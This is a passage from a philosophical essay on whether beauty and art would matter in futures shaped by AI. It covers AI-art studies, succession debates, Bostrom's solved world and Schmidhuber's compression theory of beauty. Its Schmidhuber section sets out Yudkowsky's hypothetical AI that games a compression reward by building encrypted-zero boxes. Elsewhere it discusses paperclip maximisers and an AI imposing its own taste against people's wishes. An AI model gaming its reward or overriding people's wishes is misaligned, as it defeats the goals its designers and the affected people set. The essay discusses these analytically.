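Appreciation requires a fitting emotional response, so a system that only classifies a song as sad doesn't appreciate it. We could define emotions by what they do, so that a machine counts as moved if it slows down and plays the song again. An unconscious machine might meet that definition, but it would lack the feeling that made appreciation seem worth having.

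Which of these roles a future needs depends on where aesthetic value lies:

| Where the value lies | What the future needs | Must anyone be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| In beautiful objects | Beautiful things, from any maker or none | No |
| In the experience of beauty | Appreciation, perhaps even of imaginary things | Yes |
| In beauty together with its appreciation (Moore) | Appreciation of beautiful things that really exist | Yes |
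| In excellent works, given an audience able to appreciate them (Wolf) | Art, and beings who could appreciate it | Yes |
| In achievement within an aesthetic practice (Lopes) | Skilled making, or skilled looking and listening | Unclear |

On most of these views, the audience for art matters more than the maker, although most public argument about AI and art is about whether machines can be artists. If an unconscious program writes a string quartet and people love it, Moore can count their enjoyment in full. If conscious machines make no art but enjoy looking at canyons, he can count their enjoyment too. But unconscious machines that compose music for one another and review it would add no enjoyment to World B.

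*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an online essay prompted by AI image generators, argues that a book of wonderful theorems floating in an empty universe would be a worthless lump of carbon, because it takes a reader to make it precious. Machines have, in a sense, begun to fill that role. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* describes how some writers now tailor their work for AI readers. If those readers feel nothing, a poem written only for them effectively has no audience.

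### Telling AI-made art from human art

AI systems can make things that people find beautiful, as Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed for poetry in 2024. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five written in that poet's style by an early version of ChatGPT. People correctly identified whether a poem was by the poet or the AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

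Later studies extended this to music and to more demanding readers. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard two AI-generated clips and one by human musicians, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. If success meant labelling all three correctly, tossing a coin for each clip would have succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate suggests that people had the wrong idea of what machine music sounds like. Deezer has an interest in the result, because it promotes its own technology for detecting such music.

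*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) is a stricter test. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and his co-authors, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, asked trained writers and AI models to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers themselves, compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and lower numbers favour the humans). When the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

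These results show that machines can imitate a style well enough to please expert readers. They are weaker evidence of originality, since every passage imitated an existing author, and of the ability to keep a whole novel coherent. They do not show whether the machine meant anything by what it wrote.

### Whether people value it less once they know

People tend to rate a work lower when they learn that a machine made it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 participants rated creative writing. Telling participants that AI had written a piece lowered their ratings by about 6% on average, and the penalty persisted across the many variations the researchers tried.

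Rating a text lower because an AI wrote it is a mistake if all that matters is how the words read, since the words are the same whoever wrote them. It is more reasonable if people are rating artistic value, which can include skill and meaning. A listener who admires a pianist's speed has good reason to admire the performance less after learning that the piano was playing itself.

Nine studies reported by Matan Rubin and colleagues in 2025 suggest that people's response to a message depends a lot on whether they believe somebody means it. The 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received sympathetic replies. AI had generated the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more supportive and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed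 shared feeling and care. Such replies imply that somebody feels something, so a reader who thinks a machine wrote them may doubt it. Much art implies this too, although the studies tested sympathetic messages rather than art.

For creative writing, however, the average rating was only about 6% lower when readers were told that AI had written the piece. Most of what readers valued in these short pieces therefore seems not to have depended on a human author, although the drop might be much larger for someone who has loved a novelist's books for thirty years and then learns that she never existed.

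### Judging art and appreciating it

Researchers have also compared AI models' aesthetic judgements with people's. *LitBench* (2025), by Daniel Fein and colleagues, uses 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, where readers had voted for the ones they liked. The best general-purpose model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers' preference 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models the researchers trained for the task reached 78%.

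*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, by Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, reported much weaker results for AI the same year. It combined five sets of comparisons, many made by professional writers, into a test of 4,729 judgements of writing quality. Most of the leading general-purpose models barely did better than guessing, while a model trained for the task reached 74% accuracy. Perhaps popular taste is easier to predict than professional taste. Special training helped in both studies, and newer models may do better than those of 2025.

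None of this shows that a model appreciates anything. A model can learn which stories people like in the same way that it learns which houses sell for the most money, and it doesn't need to want a house to do that. Because these models learn from people's writing, and often from people's ratings, we should expect some agreement even if they feel nothing. Disagreement wouldn't show a lack of appreciation either, since two friends can both be deeply moved by a film and have opposite opinions of it.

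We can't know whether a machine appreciates a song without knowing whether it is conscious, and we can't learn that from a test of taste. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander writes that if we are lucky, consciousness comes with information processing in general, and anything clever enough to replace us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few kinds of processing produce it. He notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing resembling them.

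### Why a superintelligence might not make art

Even a conscious superintelligence might have no interest in art. Chakrabarti, who posts online as ukc10014, asks in the abstract of his thesis whether the human habit of making and enjoying art could extend to AIs, or whether it is an accident of how one group of primates evolved. In his essay on the Good Successor, he considers this question through what art has done for humans.

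His answer begins with animals, which evolved to notice colours, patterns and symmetries, and to find some of them rewarding. In people, these simple pleasures became mixed up with abstract thought and thousands of years of culture. Making things may also have helped our ancestors to explore new ideas and attract mates, and it gave groups a durable way to pass on what they knew. It still comforts people and makes them feel closer to one another.

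Chakrabarti thinks many of these uses would disappear for a superintelligence. It would presumably not reproduce sexually, so it would not need to show off its dexterity to a mate. It would have no long childhood in which stories and songs could teach it how to live. It would also have more direct access to its own motives, so it might not need to write a poem to find out what it felt.

His most interesting reason is that AI minds might not need art to communicate. A single mind running the whole planet might have nobody to address. Several minds might be able to simulate each other or read each other's source code, and they might choose to be this transparent to avoid conflict. Art is often ambiguous, and people enjoy working out what it might mean. Minds that could look up what another mind meant would have no use for that ambiguity.

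Knowing in advance what someone will say does not seem to rule out enjoying it. Someone who has been married for forty years may know exactly how her husband's favourite joke ends and still enjoy hearing him tell it. Sharing source code also has limits as a way for minds to know each other. Chakrabarti notes that minds far apart in space might gradually diverge. If one of them were in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, its source code would be 2.5 million years out of date by the time it reached us.

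Alexander also worries that if art comes mostly from a drive to signal, AIs with a different sense of individuality may have no drive to make it. He suspects that music in particular is a spandrel, a by-product of other features of the brain rather than something that evolved for its own use. Someone building a mind from scratch could easily leave it out without noticing, and strong competition might remove it later.

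### Why it might

Chakrabarti also gives several reasons for a superintelligence to create things that we or it might call art:

1. It might simulate other minds or worlds, including the humans who built it. He compares this to ancestor worship or a visit to a museum.
2. It might make gifts for other civilisations. If it were confident of meeting aliens eventually, it could devote some of its resources to works that would improve the lives of less advanced ones.
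3. It might have something like a drive for pleasure and create things just because it enjoyed doing so.
4. It might have solved nearly every useful problem and have little else to do. He imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star and fills its time with "continual, frenzied creation".

Simulating ancestors is closer to history than to art. The owner of a perfectly accurate model of London in 1600 would learn a great deal about Shakespeare's audience, but the model need not be beautiful or mean anything. If the simulated Londoners were conscious, they would suffer from plague again. Gifts for aliens are more like art, but on Moore's view they have little or no value until the aliens enjoy them.

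The idea about spare time also assumes that the superintelligence would like making things. People who retire with plenty of money often take up painting or pottery because they already had some love of it. A paperclip maximiser that had solved all its other problems would use its spare time to make more paperclips. Chakrabarti appeals here to evolution's tendency to repurpose old traits, as it seems to have done with art, but a mind that can redesign itself may remove its old traits instead.

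The third reason is the most important, because a machine that enjoyed creating things could be both artist and audience. It also explains the least, since the question was whether a superintelligence would have such a drive at all. He accepts that his main conclusion is extreme uncertainty.

His doubts about existing models have held up less well than his doubts about superintelligence. In 2023 he thought their impoverished inner workings severely limited them as artists, because they had no bodies to keep alive and no evolutionary inheritance. Newer models still have neither, but they can write passages that expert readers prefer to the work of trained writers. He may still be right that models are limited as artists in the fuller sense of having something of their own to express.

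### Whether the uses of art give it its value

Art could still have value in the world of a superintelligence that had none of the human uses for it. Nobody knows for certain why people painted the bulls and horses at Lascaux about 17,000 years ago. They may have wanted to teach children, please a spirit or impress a rival, but the quality of the paintings doesn't change when archaeologists revise their explanations. Nor does serving such a purpose make something great art, since an expensive watch can also impress a rival.

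The same test gives a different result for communication. If we learned that wind and rain had produced the bulls by chance, they might look just as beautiful, but we would lose the sense that someone long ago had seen what we see. That sense is part of the paintings' meaning, and so part of their artistic value. A civilisation of perfectly transparent minds might therefore lose something we value in art, even if it kept all the beauty.

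Courtship and childhood help explain how humans came to have art, but they don't seem to be part of what makes art good. A machine that had never courted anyone could still love a sonnet. If machines turn out to be indifferent to beauty, that may simply be because nobody built them to care about it.

### Art as a test for successors

Some people would welcome AI as humanity's heir. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on how to build a "Worthy Successor". One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI could instead remain a tool that helps humans flourish.

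Alexander describes a quarrel in which the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Alexander can imagine being on either side, and he tells two stories. In the hopeful one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, argue about philosophy and make art that we couldn't understand. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone, makes no art, builds no monuments, and does science only to improve its machinery.

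These stories differ in almost every way, so we can't tell from them how much the art matters. His list of conditions is more helpful. He wants successors to be conscious and to be distinct individuals, and he hopes they will care about art, science and philosophy. He says that losing consciousness might be "a total loss", but he makes no such claim about art. He also thinks that even successors who met all these conditions would have no right to replace us by force. If aliens came to kill us and take the Earth, we could rightly defend ourselves, even if they were conscious and made good art.

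The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact test in his 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*. He calls an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what we want, a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI would lead to World E, worth 1, and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9.

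This lets us estimate how much art would matter to the choice. A kind and clever successor with no sense of beauty would give us something like World D. If we average welfare, knowledge and beauty, D is worth 0.67, which is too low to justify handing over control at the 10% risk Christiano chose. Someone who thinks D is worth 0.95 should hand over control. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* points out that Christiano gave little support for the 10% figure. At a 40% risk, a score of 0.67 would be high enough for the same successor to pass.

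Christiano looked for kindness rather than art. He imagined simulating evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then handing over control only if its members would treat a civilisation in their own power equally well. He thought the moral value of such a civilisation probably didn't depend on very fine details. He still preferred to build aligned AI, because that would leave us free to hand over control later. He roughly guessed that unaligned AI might recover 25% of the value we would otherwise lose by building it, but said that with more thought he could change that figure to zero or to more than 90%.

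*Philosophical Cyborg*, written partly with GPT-4, discusses Christiano's essay and asks whether we could call a civilisation nice or valuable if we could see no creative outlet in it. Whether it is nice and whether it is valuable are separate questions. A village that never sings may be full of kind people, and it would pass Christiano's test of cooperation, but a visitor might still think the villagers were missing something. The appendix is GPT-4's version of the piece in the voice of Golem XIV, a scornful supercomputer from Stanisław Lem's fiction. It calls the demand for visible creativity an example of human arrogance.

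*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people dismiss unaligned AI too quickly because they picture the paperclip maximiser. The warning is reasonable, since most possible machines are not paperclip maximisers, but a machine may have a rich mental life and still have no interest in music.

Critics of AI succession often object to testing whether humanity deserves to survive. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that we shouldn't reduce our worth to a single ability, such as intelligence, and then feel obliged to step aside for whatever has more of it. The same could be said of art. If humanity deserved to survive only because it painted well, a better painter would have a claim to our planet, which is absurd. Others compare their preference for humans to a parent's love, since a parent wouldn't exchange her children for cleverer and kinder ones.

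These are good reasons for people to refuse to be replaced, but they don't show that a civilisation of AIs would lack aesthetic value. An impartial observer of the kind Chakrabarti had in mind wouldn't have to share a parent's preference. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* also welcomes the idea of peaceful, "artful" and friendly aliens, which suggests that certain qualities matter more than belonging to our species.

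*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of AI replacing humanity as a way to avoid distress. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and it is less painful to believe that our replacement would be noble or inevitable. This may well be true of some people, but it leaves open whether the machines would enjoy Schubert's music or anything else.

### Art that we could never understand

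Alexander compares the art of future machines to James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which would mean nothing to a caveman but is still art. The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. A caveman's baby raised in Dublin could probably learn to enjoy *Ulysses*, which is full of food, sex, jokes and jealousy, but a wholly alien art might contain nothing that any human could learn to enjoy.

Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. As civilisations become stranger, he thinks, our judgements about them become less certain and eventually stop applying. He asks what murder could mean to a mind that can copy itself without limit. By this standard, alien art wouldn't add to a future's worth. But art can have value that we fail to recognise, just as an orchestra's music is no worse because a deaf man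 in the audience can't hear it.

An AI's taste could seem strange to us because of what it responds to or because of how it responds. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and we can't. If a conscious machine could see these markings and took delight in them, we would have no reason to discount its delight, because it would be responding to real qualities much as we respond to a sunset.

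A response unlike any human feeling is harder to assess. Suppose the machine enters such a state whenever it contemplates the orbits of a triple star. If it attends to the orbits for their own sake, finds doing so rewarding, and learns to notice more over time, it seems fair to call this appreciation, even if we have no word for the feeling. If the state merely helps it steer around the stars, it is more like a sensor reading than appreciation.

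The hardest case is a conscious machine that loves only paperclips. A hedonist should count its pleasure in full. So should anyone who thinks a thing is beautiful if it tends to please those who contemplate it, unless they can explain why only human contemplation matters. On Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory, which ties beauty to how simply an observer can encode a thing, the trillionth identical paperclip could be as beautiful to the machine as the first, though no longer interesting. If beauty is independent of anyone's taste, as Moore believed, the machine may have found beauty in paperclips that we have missed, or it may have bad taste, and we would have no obvious way to find out which.

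Forethought discusses a general version of this worry, that AIs pursuing the good might create something alien to us. One answer is that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively good is what we would want after ideal reflection. If so, a wiser version of us would be glad of the triple-star concerts, though this doesn't help us judge them now. Another answer is a compromise in which present human values govern the space around us and distant regions are used for whatever has the most value. People who love Mozart could then keep his music and give up only distant galaxies they would never visit.

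## Making beauty an aim

People alive today will influence how much art their descendants have, and perhaps whether machines enjoy any. They will have to act before philosophers agree on whether beauty is good for its own sake.

### What remains worth doing in a solved world

Twenty years after his stories of outsourcers and drudges, Bostrom asked in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would happen if things went right instead. He imagines a world where people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, human labour is obsolete, and people can reshape human nature as they please. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort. In *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts this world with older utopias, which still have sickness and scarcity but handle them better.

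Losing the need for effort outside paid work is a bigger problem than losing the work itself. A woman who runs to stay fit could let tiny machines condition her muscles while she sleeps, and a student could have a language edited into his brain. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes a harsher example from the book, in which a machine might bring up children so well that parents who insisted on doing it themselves would slightly harm them. A child's drawing for her parents is one of the few things a machine couldn't do better.

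Most art is less likely than most work to lose its purpose in such a world, for a similar reason. A plumber has work because pipes leak, so he would have nothing to do if a machine repaired every pipe. But a choir doesn't sing to meet a need for more songs, so its members could carry on even if a machine sang better. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. A composer who writes only because the world needs her music, however, would lose her reason to write if machines met that need.

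Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against a life without purpose. The first is pleasure, and the second is the texture of experience, meaning what an experience contains besides pleasure. Two people might be equally happy while one stares at a wall and the other looks at the night sky and understands the physics of the stars. Bostrom also recommends activity done for its own sake, like the choir's singing, and artificial purposes, such as climbing Everest when a helicopter could take you there. The last defence is our ties to other people and their customs, which can give someone a reason to make a present by hand. He suggests that people could arrange each day "with artistic ingenuity" to make it a small masterpiece.

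Beauty could have a place in all five, but texture matters most here because it distinguishes World E, which has beauty and appreciation, from a World D with enough extra holidays to make its people equally happy. Bostrom warns that people with perfect technology might turn themselves into "pleasure blobs", which passively enjoy an artificial contentment. His discussion of texture doesn't prove that E is better, because the warning depends on the view that what we enjoy matters as well as how much we enjoy it, and hedonists reject that view.

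Bostrom has also spoken of quiet or subtle values, and The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* lists aesthetic values among them. People can overlook these values when they are busy with something urgent. A family rushing to catch a train barely notices the station's beautiful roof, but if the train is two hours late, someone may look up. In a solved world, nobody would be rushing, and goods that depend on an emergency, such as a brave rescue, would be rare. Beauty would then be a larger share of the goods people could still choose. This would make it more important but not necessary, because friendship and understanding would remain too.

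To prepare for such a world, Bostrom wants a culture that emphasises enjoyment and appreciation over usefulness, starting with a complete change in what schools teach. A complete change seems premature, since children who leave school next year will still need to earn a living. But spending a few hours a week learning to listen to music would be worthwhile even if the solved world never came, because most people already have some free time, and many will have decades of it when they retire.

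### Whether better music would spoil Mozart

In an earlier essay, Bostrom predicted that enhanced beings would enjoy music that is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects in *Beauty* (2022), a published conversation with Elaine Scarry. He asks why anyone would want something that has great value for us now to lose all that value.

Hauskeller thinks Bostrom's prediction treats beauty as comparative, like size. An elephant is large only compared with smaller things, and would seem tiny beside a mountain. If beauty worked the same way, Mozart would become ugly as soon as something much better came along. Hauskeller replies that beauty isn't comparative. When a melody absorbs us, we stop thinking about other beautiful things, and the melody seems perfect.

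This describes absorption well, but it doesn't show that beauty has no degrees. A hungry man may think only of his sandwich even though there are better ones. Hauskeller also doesn't need such a strong claim. If hearing Mozart is worth 10 and hearing the new music is worth 100, hearing Mozart is still worth 10, as it was before.

Scarry, a literary scholar, agrees with Bostrom that the greatest imaginable good would have to involve beauty, but sees no reason it would spoil what we already love. She says he treats beauty like a drawer with room for only so many things. Readers didn't stop revering Sappho when Keats came along 25 centuries later. If one of Saturn's rings moved to Earth, we would probably still love the moon. Scarry also expects that enhanced beings would enjoy Mozart more than we do, because they would hear more of what he did.

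Her examples are convincing, but other examples support Bostrom. Someone who has drunk good coffee for a year may find that the instant coffee he used to like now tastes of cardboard. Whether Mozart would keep his appeal, as Sappho has, or lose it like instant coffee depends on the listener and the music. Works with a lot in them would probably last better, since a sharper ear would find more to enjoy. People who could design their own minds might also be able to keep an old pleasure while adding a new one, and Hauskeller's objection gives them a good reason to try.

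Some of the distaste for Bostrom's prediction may also arise because a very different future can feel like somebody else's life. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom observes that our goals and our sense of who we are depend on our present situation. We also can't experience the art of that future, so we imagine only the loss of the art we have now.

Hauskeller goes further than Scarry's examples require, saying that a world without any beauty would not be worth living in, whatever else it contained. This is close to the threshold claim, which would make World D worthless. His reason is that goodness without beauty isn't really goodness. A kind act, for instance, is beautiful in its kindness. But if kindness counts as beauty, a future could meet his condition even if it had no songs or pleasant views.

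### Machines that care about beauty

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has named beauty as one of the three most important ingredients for AI. When he introduced the company in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He had added beauty by late 2025, when he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath on a podcast that the ingredients were "Truth and beauty and curiosity" (Newsio, *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI*, 2025). He said more about truth, warning that an AI that repeats falsehoods can be very dangerous.

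Saying that a good future needs beauty leaves open what engineers should build. A machine could recognise beauty, make beautiful things for people who want them, or want the world to be beautiful by its own standards. Only the last involves an AI that cares about beauty, and it is also the riskiest. Knowledge of beauty makes an AI useful, but an AI that wants beauty for itself might change things against people's wishes, which would be unhelpful even if its taste were better than theirs.

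A machine built to pursue beauty would not necessarily care about people. It might protect us because we make art or are part of a beautiful world, but it might also prefer a lifeless nebula to a city, or keep a few hundred violinists and get rid of everyone else. People who want AI to be kind to them should make kindness one of its explicit aims.

It would also be a mistake to expect machines to develop a love of beauty on their own. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, addresses the common belief that a superintelligence would surely value beauty because beauty is useful to humans. But a machine could look for short proofs, for example, without finding them elegant. Anyone who wants machines to love beauty will have to work out how to instill that love.

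### A formula for interest

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has one of the few theories of beauty precise enough to program. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from data compression, which makes a computer file smaller by exploiting its patterns. A file of a million zeros shrinks to almost nothing, because "write a million zeros" is enough to recreate it. A record of a million coin tosses hardly shrinks. Schmidhuber thinks brains also compress what they see and hear. A face close to the average of the faces you know takes little storage, because your brain needs to record only how it differs from that average.

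On his theory, among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one that the observer can describe most briefly. Let *B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) be the beauty of some data *D* for an observer *O* at time *t*, so that *B* rises as the number of bits needed to describe *D* falls. Interest, *I*, is then the rate at which beauty increases:

*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*

A song shows how the two differ. The figures are invented, and beauty is simply the number of bits with a minus sign in front:

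| Hearing | Bits needed | Beauty | Interest since the last hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | −1,000 | not yet defined |
| Second | 700 | −700 | 300 |
| Third | 600 | −600 | 100 |
| Fourth | 600 | −600 | 0 |

Schmidhuber thinks that curious minds seek interest, not beauty. By the fourth hearing, a song can be as beautiful to a listener as it will ever be, and still be boring. A mind that sought only the briefest descriptions could sit in a dark room forever, because darkness takes so little to describe. Random static is boring too, because it has no pattern to learn. People therefore look for songs that are new enough for them to learn something from, but familiar enough that they can learn it.

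Schmidhuber's theory explains why we tire of a song we have just heard ten times, and why people who have studied Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more. It explains lasting love for a work less well. Some people look at the same painting every morning for forty years, long after they have stopped learning anything obvious from it. Schmidhuber could say that they are still noticing small things. He also excludes some things we ordinarily call beautiful, such as a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because that pleasure comes from the kiss.

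The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk Schmidhuber gave that year, objected that there may be simple equations behind Jackson Pollock's drips of paint, but people admire the painting rather than the equations. This is only partly fair, because on Schmidhuber's theory the pleasure comes from gradually finding order in the painting, which nobody could do without looking at it. But the objection is right that a short description can leave out most of what we value. We would still want to see the canvas even if someone found a formula that reproduced the painting exactly.

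### A box of encrypted zeros

Yudkowsky writes in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber proposed in the 2009 talk that improving compression would be the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis's live report describes only a theory of how intelligence, art and humour work, so the proposal may have been a small part of the talk. Improving compression would be an attractive goal if it worked as Schmidhuber expected, since an AI that pursued it would do science and create art.

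During the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that it would do something else:

1. The AI builds a box that produces a very regular string, such as a million zeros.
2. The box encrypts the string with a random secret key. The result looks like a million coin tosses, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it.
3. The box reveals the key, which might be 256 bits long.
4. The AI can now describe the whole string with the key, the encryption method and "a million zeros", which together take up very little space.
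5. The AI has saved nearly a million bits, and the box starts again with a new key.

The song in the table saved 400 bits in all, while one round with the box saves about 2,500 times as many. An AI whose only aim was to improve its compression would therefore build as many boxes as it could and compose no music.

Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum. Schmidhuber compared the activities he could think of and found that art and science scored highest, but the AI would search a much larger set, including some that no person would bother to consider. In Yudkowsky's simpler example, an AI with the goal of producing smiles turns all the matter it can reach into tiny smiling faces. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, raised the related caveat that things can be interesting by Schmidhuber's definition without being interesting to people.

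Schmidhuber's 2008 paper contains the materials for a partial reply. The reward in his formal version is

*r* = *C*(*p*ₒₗₔ, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₙₑ𝓌, *h*)

where *h* is everything the AI has observed so far, *p*ₒₗₔ and *p*ₙₑ𝓌 are its old and new compression programs, and *C* is the number of bits that each needs. Both programs have to work on the same data. Once the box has revealed the key, the key is part of *h*. If the old program already knew how to use keys, it would shrink the string just as well as the new one, and the reward would be zero. The AI earns a reward only for getting better at compression, and not for receiving data that has become easy to compress.

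This blocks the simplest version of the trick, but not every version. The box could invent a new kind of code each time, so that the AI always had a little more to learn. A program that had to build each key into itself before using it would also improve with every key. The AI would then spend forever on something like crosswords with meaningless answers.

Schmidhuber also allows for other kinds of reward, such as rewards for doing what a teacher asks, and in his example he adds them together. This helps only if the other rewards are large enough. If the reward is a million for building a box and ten for obeying the teacher, the AI will build boxes.

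Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the older measures show how much a system has learned only after it has done the learning. A system that chooses its own tasks needs to know beforehand which ones are promising. They therefore define interest as expected future progress, and prove that this expectation falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Tests on three simple kinds of computing system agreed with the theory. This could help a machine to abandon a hopeless problem, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because an AI that built the box itself would know that a breakthrough was due as soon as the key arrived.

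Engineers could train a machine on people's judgements of beauty instead of giving it a formula. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss systems that use a language model, trained on human writing, to predict what people would find interesting. This has worked in practice, and such a model would probably rate a quartet above a box of zeros. But Yudkowsky warns that a complicated goal learned from examples may still be maximized by something strange. A machine that pushed a learned score as high as possible might find patterns that score highly but that no person would want to look at. Limited tasks are safer. A machine asked to design a pleasant park for one site, with neighbours able to reject the plan, has much less room to go wrong than one told to make the universe beautiful.

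### Acting while unsure

Planners who can't define beauty and doubt that it matters for its own sake may still have good reason to protect it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a future without art would lose 30% of its value, and a 90% chance that it would lose nothing. Suppose also that devoting 0.1% of all resources to art would prevent the loss. The expected gain is 10% of 30%, or 3% of the future's value. Taking those resources from other uses would give up about 0.1% of the future's value, so the expected gain is about thirty times as large.

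The planners could be much more doubtful and reach the same answer. They would break even at a credence of about 0.33%, or one in three hundred. The calculation also assumes that art would certainly disappear without the spending, which is far from clear, since people sing without subsidies. Changing these assumptions changes the result:

| Assumptions | Expected gain | Worth 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
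| As above | 3% | Yes |
| Credence of 1% instead of 10% | 0.3% | Yes |
| An 80% chance that art would survive anyway | 0.6% | Yes |
| Both changes | 0.06% | No |

How much value would be lost is also a guess. If value is proportional to resources, as some views hold, giving up 0.1% of resources loses about 0.1% of the value. A civilisation with more resources than it can use would lose much less.

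The most doubtful assumption is that we can compare value across moral theories. The 3% comes from a theory on which art matters greatly, while most of the loss comes from theories on which it doesn't. Subtracting one from the other requires a common scale, and the calculation implicitly uses one on which the best possible future is equally valuable on every theory.

Suppose instead that the best future is worth 100 units on the theory that favours art and 10,000 on its rival, which has the other 90% of the planners' credence. Protecting art still has an expected gain of 3 units. But on the rival theory it gives up 0.1% of the future, which is now worth 10 units, so the expected loss is 9 units and the planners should not spend the money. The answer changes when the rival theory's stakes are about 33 times those of the theory that favours art, and philosophers have no agreed way to find out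 whether they are that high. Setting the best futures equal is also a choice, but it prevents the answer from depending on which theory assigns more value to everything.

Even if the planners accept the comparison, the same reasoning applies to wilderness, sport, religious ritual and anything else that might matter a great deal. At 0.1% of all resources each, protecting ten such things would use 1%, which seems reasonable, but protecting a thousand would use everything. The 0.1% might also do more good elsewhere. For example, if it would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points, the planners should spend it on that first.

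Early spending on art can be unusually good value because some losses are permanent. Recording the last three singers who know a tradition takes a few days and a microphone, but it becomes impossible once they die. Later generations can delete the recordings if they don't want them. Setting aside places and money for living artists, as Bostrom's taxes and subsidies might do, would be more expensive, but it would help protect people's desire to sing, which an archive can't do.

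### Whose taste

A plan to protect beauty must specify which kinds of beauty to protect, and the people who build the most powerful machines could end up deciding this for everyone, even without intending to. Suppose 60 people in a town like pop songs best and 40 like folk songs best, and a machine makes whatever most people prefer. It will make a thousand pop songs and no folk songs. If each person needs only a few good songs to be happy, the folk fans go without while the pop fans get far more than they can use.

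Schmidhuber's theory supports variety. He says that any theory of good art has to include the observer, because what counts as good depends on what the observer already knows. A song that fascinates a beginner may bore a professional, and neither is mistaken. If he is right, no song is the most beautiful regardless of who is listening. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a similar point about machines, which know different things from us and learn in different ways, so a machine's favourite music could be useless to people and vice versa.

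Scarry defends variety without making beauty depend on what each observer knows. She compares beauty to colour, which we learn to see. She says a small child takes years to distinguish red from green reliably, but an average adult can tell about 26,000 colours apart. Practice likewise helps us find beauty in more and more things, rather than narrowing them down to a single winner. Some, like the sky, please nearly everyone, while others, like the position of a fallen leaf, please one person on one morning. Scarry thinks we are lucky that we don't all choose the same partner, or even the same design of house.

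Planners have little reason to keep only one artistic tradition, even if Moore is right that beauty doesn't depend on anyone's taste and one tradition really is the best, because they may not know which it is. Suppose there are ten traditions, and the planners have a 30% chance of picking the best. Keeping only their favourite would probably lose the best one for good, while keeping all ten would preserve it and let their descendants go on arguing about which it is. The best art may also depend on more than one tradition, as jazz depended on both African and European music.

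Keeping traditions open is different from forcing people to continue them. A government that made a fisherman's daughter learn her grandmother's songs would be using her to preserve them. She should be free to learn the songs, change them, or move to the city and play techno instead. Some traditions also don't deserve protection in their old form. For centuries, Italian choirs prized the voices of men castrated as boys. That practice should not return, no matter how beautiful the singing was. Other singers can perform the music.

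Leaving people free doesn't guarantee variety either. If one company's AI produces songs that nearly everybody likes a little more than local ones, the local songs may disappear even though nobody has banned them. Planners who wanted to prevent this could pay local musicians and teachers, and let people choose between several AI systems trained on different tastes. They would still have to decide which traditions to fund, and their own taste would influence that decision. Giving part of the money to listeners, to spend on whatever music they like, would limit that influence.
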